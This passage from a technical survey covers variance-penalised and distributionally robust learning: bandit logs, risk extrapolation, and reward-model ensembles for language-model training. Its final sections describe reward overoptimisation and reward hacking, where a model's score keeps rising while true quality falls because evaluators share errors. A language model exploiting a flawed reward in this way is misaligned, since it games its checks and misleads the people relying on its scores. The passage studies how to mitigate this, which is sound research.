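where $s^2(\pi)$ is the sample variance of the reweighted losses. They derive this from Maurer and Pontil's uniform bound. They also cap each weight at a number $M$, because the last term of the bound is proportional to the largest possible weight. A lower cap makes the estimate steadier but biases it.

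Suppose the log contains 50 clicks from 990 showings of A and one click from ten showings of B. The method subtracts $\lambda$ standard errors from each click rate, and one standard error is 0.7 percentage points for A and 10 for B. The table also shows two robust versions.

| Score, per cent | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted estimate | 5.1 | 10.0 |
| Minus one standard error | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Minus two standard errors | 3.7 | −10.0 |
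| Worst case over the matching χ² ball (two standard errors) | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Empirical-likelihood lower bound, 95 per cent interval | 3.8 | 0.6 |

With $\lambda=1$ the website would choose B only after two or more clicks, which happens in about 6 per cent of logs. This caution also makes the website more likely to reject B when B is better. If B's true click rate were 10 per cent, the website would choose B in 63 per cent of logs using the plain estimate and in only 26 per cent using the penalised one.

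The losses have to lie between −1 and 0. If a click counted as 0 and no click as 1, an advertisement that the website had never shown would have an estimated loss of 0 with no variance, which is the best possible score. On the scale from −1 to 0, an estimate of 0 is the worst possible. This problem does not arise with full information, because adding a constant to every loss does not change the decision that ERM chooses.

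Swaminathan and Joachims tested the method on four labelled data sets by simulating a log. A policy trained on 5 per cent of the examples guessed the labels, and the log recorded how many guesses were wrong but not which ones. Compared with plain reweighting using the same optimiser, the penalty lowered the expected number of wrong labels by 0.3 to 25 per cent.

Their policies choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of a score. The estimated loss is not convex for these policies even when $\lambda=0$, so the convexity argument for the robust form does not apply here.

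### The same penalty from a divergence ball

Faury, Tanielian and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, treat the reweighted loss as an ordinary loss and take its worst case over a divergence ball around the log. For a small enough χ² ball this gives exactly the objective above, with $\lambda=\sqrt{2\rho}$. (Their χ² has no factor of ½, so their radius is $2r$.)

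*Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) describes the two methods as equivalent, but this holds only when the radius is small enough, and large weights can make that condition very restrictive. B's single click counts as a loss of −100, while the mean loss is −0.1, so the formula is exact only up to a radius of about 0.0005, which corresponds to $\lambda=1$. At $\lambda=2$ the direct penalty gives B an impossible click rate of −10 per cent, while the worst case over the ball stays at zero.

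Faury and colleagues also propose a KL version, which minimises the average of the reweighted losses $u_i$ with weights proportional to $e^{\delta u_i}$. With a small fixed $\delta$ this is approximately a Markowitz objective. Their adaptive version recalculates $\delta$ as $\sqrt{2r/V}$ at every step, where $V$ is the current variance, and the penalty becomes $\sqrt{2rV}$, a multiple of the standard deviation. (Their general expansion prints $\sqrt{rV}$ for every divergence, which is right only if $\varphi''(1)=2$.)

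They repeated the simulated-log experiment 20 times. The table gives the expected number of wrong labels per test example.

| Method | Scene | Yeast | News topics | TMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 1.529 | 5.542 | 1.462 | 3.435 |
| Reweighting only | 1.163 | 4.658 | 0.930 | 2.776 |
| Standard-deviation penalty | 1.157 | 4.535 | 0.918 | 2.191 |
| KL, fixed $\delta$ | 1.146 | 4.604 | 0.922 | 2.136 |
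| KL, adaptive $\delta$ | 1.128 | 4.553 | 0.783 | 2.126 |
| Training on the full labels | 0.646 | 2.817 | 0.341 | 1.187 |

The adaptive KL method beat the standard-deviation penalty on three of the four data sets, but only the gain on news topics was large. With longer logs, tested on two of the data sets, the penalised and KL methods became indistinguishable, as the expansion predicts for a radius that shrinks with $n$.

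Another reason to look for alternatives is that the variance term needs a pass over all the data, which scales badly (*Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, 2025). Swaminathan and Joachims reduce the computation by replacing the standard deviation with a quadratic upper bound, whose constants they recalculate once per pass over the data.

### A ball that respects the weights

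The weights $\pi(a|z)/p$ must average 1 under the true distribution, but the χ² ball does not enforce this. *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits* (Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro, 2019) adds this condition to a ball defined by the KL divergence with its arguments swapped. The lowest expected reward over the distributions that remain serves as a lower bound for each policy, and the method chooses the policy with the highest bound.

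In the example, the condition fixes B's share of the showings at 1 per cent, so the bound depends only on B's one click in ten showings. The bound is 0.6 per cent and, unlike the estimate minus two standard errors, can never be negative. The set may also contain one extreme outcome that is missing from the log, so the lower bound is below 1 even if every recorded reward was 1.

On 40 data sets, their 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 97.5 per cent of the time. Intervals from the normal approximation were almost the same width and contained it 91.2 per cent of the time. They then learned policies from logs generated in seven ways, which gave 280 comparisons with a strong existing system. Maximising the lower bound was significantly better in 99, worse in 28 and no different in 153. Maximising their point estimate was better in 57 and worse in 16, so using the lower bound led to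 more wins and more losses. *Bayesian Inference of Contextual Bandit Policies via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) develops a Bayesian version for evaluating policies.

### Variance between training environments

The weights in an uncertainty set can also apply to whole environments, such as the hospitals that supplied the data. Group-robust training guards against every mixture of these environments. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues (2020) extend this by letting some weights be negative. They also propose minimising the sum of the environments' losses plus a multiple of the variance of those losses, which is simpler and which they found more stable.

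Their main example is classifying coloured images of handwritten digits as low or high. Shape predicts the recorded class 75 per cent of the time. Colour predicts it 80 and 90 per cent of the time in two training environments, but only 10 per cent of the time in the test environment. The colour rule therefore has error rates of 0.2 and 0.1 in training, while the shape rule has 0.25 in both, so every mixture of the training environments favours colour. With weights of 1.5 and −0.5, the colour rule's error is $1.5\times0.2-0.5\times0.1=0.25$, the same as for shape. These weights describe a possible environment in which colour is right 75 per cent of the time. The test environment corresponds to weights of 8 and −7.

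For two environments the weights are $\tfrac12(1\pm k)$, and the weighted loss is the mean plus $k$ standard deviations. Shape has the lower weighted loss when $k$ is above 2, but $k$ cannot exceed 1 if the weights are non-negative. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) prove in *Risk Variance Penalization* that, for any number of environments, the standard-deviation formula holds at every radius of a χ² ball if the weights can be negative enough. They call the resulting penalty equivalent to the minimax version of risk extrapolation. That claim is too strong for more than two environments, because the coefficient that makes the two objectives match varies from model to model.

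A negative weight makes the objective improve when the loss in the easiest environment rises. This was a defect when we compared options where one was never worse than the other, but here it is deliberate, because a model must give up some training accuracy to stop using colour. The variance penalty gave 71.5 per cent accuracy in training and 68.7 per cent in the test environment. The figures were 87.4 and 17.1 per cent for ERM, and 88.9 and 22.3 per cent for minimising the loss in the worst training environment.

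The evidence beyond this example is weaker. Krueger and colleagues report tuning some of their digit results on the test data. On four data sets from the DomainBed suite, where tuning used only the training environments, the variance penalty and ERM scored within one percentage point of each other. The method also does badly when some environments are inherently noisier than others, because it may equalise the losses by making predictions worse in the less noisy ones.

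### Scoring with several reward models

Developers of language models often train a reward model on human comparisons of responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. As with the advertisements, a response can score highly because the reward model overestimates it, not only because it is good. After a while the score keeps rising while the true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

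In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They compared the average score with two more cautious rules, the lowest score and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance of the scores.

The following derivation links the two cautious rules by applying the χ² results to the models instead of the data. Give each of $J$ models a weight $1/J$, and take the lowest expected score over all weights within a χ² radius $r$. For small $r$ this is

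$$\text{mean}-\sqrt{2r}\times\text{standard deviation of the scores}.$$

The best score can be at most $\sqrt{J-1}$ standard deviations above the mean, so the formula is exact for every response if $r\le 1/(2(J-1))$. Putting all the weight on one model gives a divergence of $(J-1)/2$, so the worst case is the lowest score once $r$ reaches that value. For five models, these two thresholds are $r=0.125$ and $r=2$.

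Suppose five reward models give response A scores of 9, 8, 7, 6 and 0, which have mean 6 and variance 10. The worst-case mean over a ball of radius $r$ is 5 at $r=0.05$, 1.57 at $r=1$ and 0 at $r=2$. If all five models give response B a score of 5, A ranks higher by the average, but B ranks higher by the worst-case mean for any $r$ above 0.05.

Coste and colleagues' rule uses the variance because it corresponds to a penalty on divergence, with $\lambda=\delta/2$. When a model's weight would become negative, the variance rule is too pessimistic. With $\lambda=1$, it scores the disputed response at −4, although no model scored it below 0 and the worst case under the χ² penalty is 1.

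Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, connect the same rules through the entropic formula for KL. The formula approaches the mean score when the penalty on divergence is very large and the lowest score when it is very small, and it gives the variance rule exactly when scores are normally distributed. They suggest setting this penalty equal to the coefficient that already keeps the language model close to its starting point, though they acknowledge that the two have different roles. They also calculate that a variance estimated from five models has a relative error of about 71 per cent.

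In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, a much larger reward model stood in for human judgement, and they flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. When they kept the best-scoring of up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles did about 75 per cent better than a single model on average. Using the ensemble's average score still led to overoptimisation, but using the two cautious rules did not. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules needed a small additional penalty for moving away from the starting model to prevent this. Without those rules, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced quality. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule to a method that learns directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model.

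### Errors that all the models share

Every distribution in a ball over the models reweights the same scores. If all five models overrate a response, so does every reweighting, and both cautious rules accept it.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that an error shared by every model cannot be detected from the scores alone. Each model's score is the response's true quality plus that model's error. If we add any amount to the quality and subtract it from every model's error, all the scores stay the same.

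They also show how correlation between the errors affects an average of $J$ models. If each error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation is $\gamma$, the error of the average score has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\gamma\right),$$

while the expected variance between the scores is $\sigma^2\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\gamma)$. For five models with $\sigma=1$, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 raises the variance of the average's error from 0.2 to 0.92 and lowers the variance between the scores from 0.8 to 0.08. The spread penalty therefore shrinks as the shared error grows.

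Searching over more responses makes this worse. If the errors are normally distributed, the bound on how far the winning response's average score exceeds its quality, ignoring any constant offset, is $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, where $v$ is the variance of the average's error and $K$ is the number of responses. With 12,500 responses and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' errors, the bound is 3.4 for an average of five models and 3.1 for an unlimited number.

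Other recent work finds the same limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the quality reached with an ensemble of $n$ unbiased reward models approaches the optimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$, but warns that models fine-tuned from the same base model share mistakes that averaging does not remove. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on the judgements of several evaluators improved at first. With longer training, its reward kept rising while its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell, because most evaluators rewarded the same flawed reasoning patterns.

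An uncertainty set that allows the scores themselves to change can include an error that the scores share. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) puts a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of reward functions and reduces it to a set of possible average rewards for each prompt. We still cannot tell from the scores how large that ball should be.

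That requires a measure of quality from outside the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab show that any noise in such a measure enters every model's estimated error and looks exactly like a shared mistake. With two outside measures whose errors are independent of each other and of the models' errors, we can estimate the models' errors against each measure, and the covariance between the two sets of estimated errors recovers the true error covariance. Afrin and Shihab recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, because two similar language models may well make the same mistakes.
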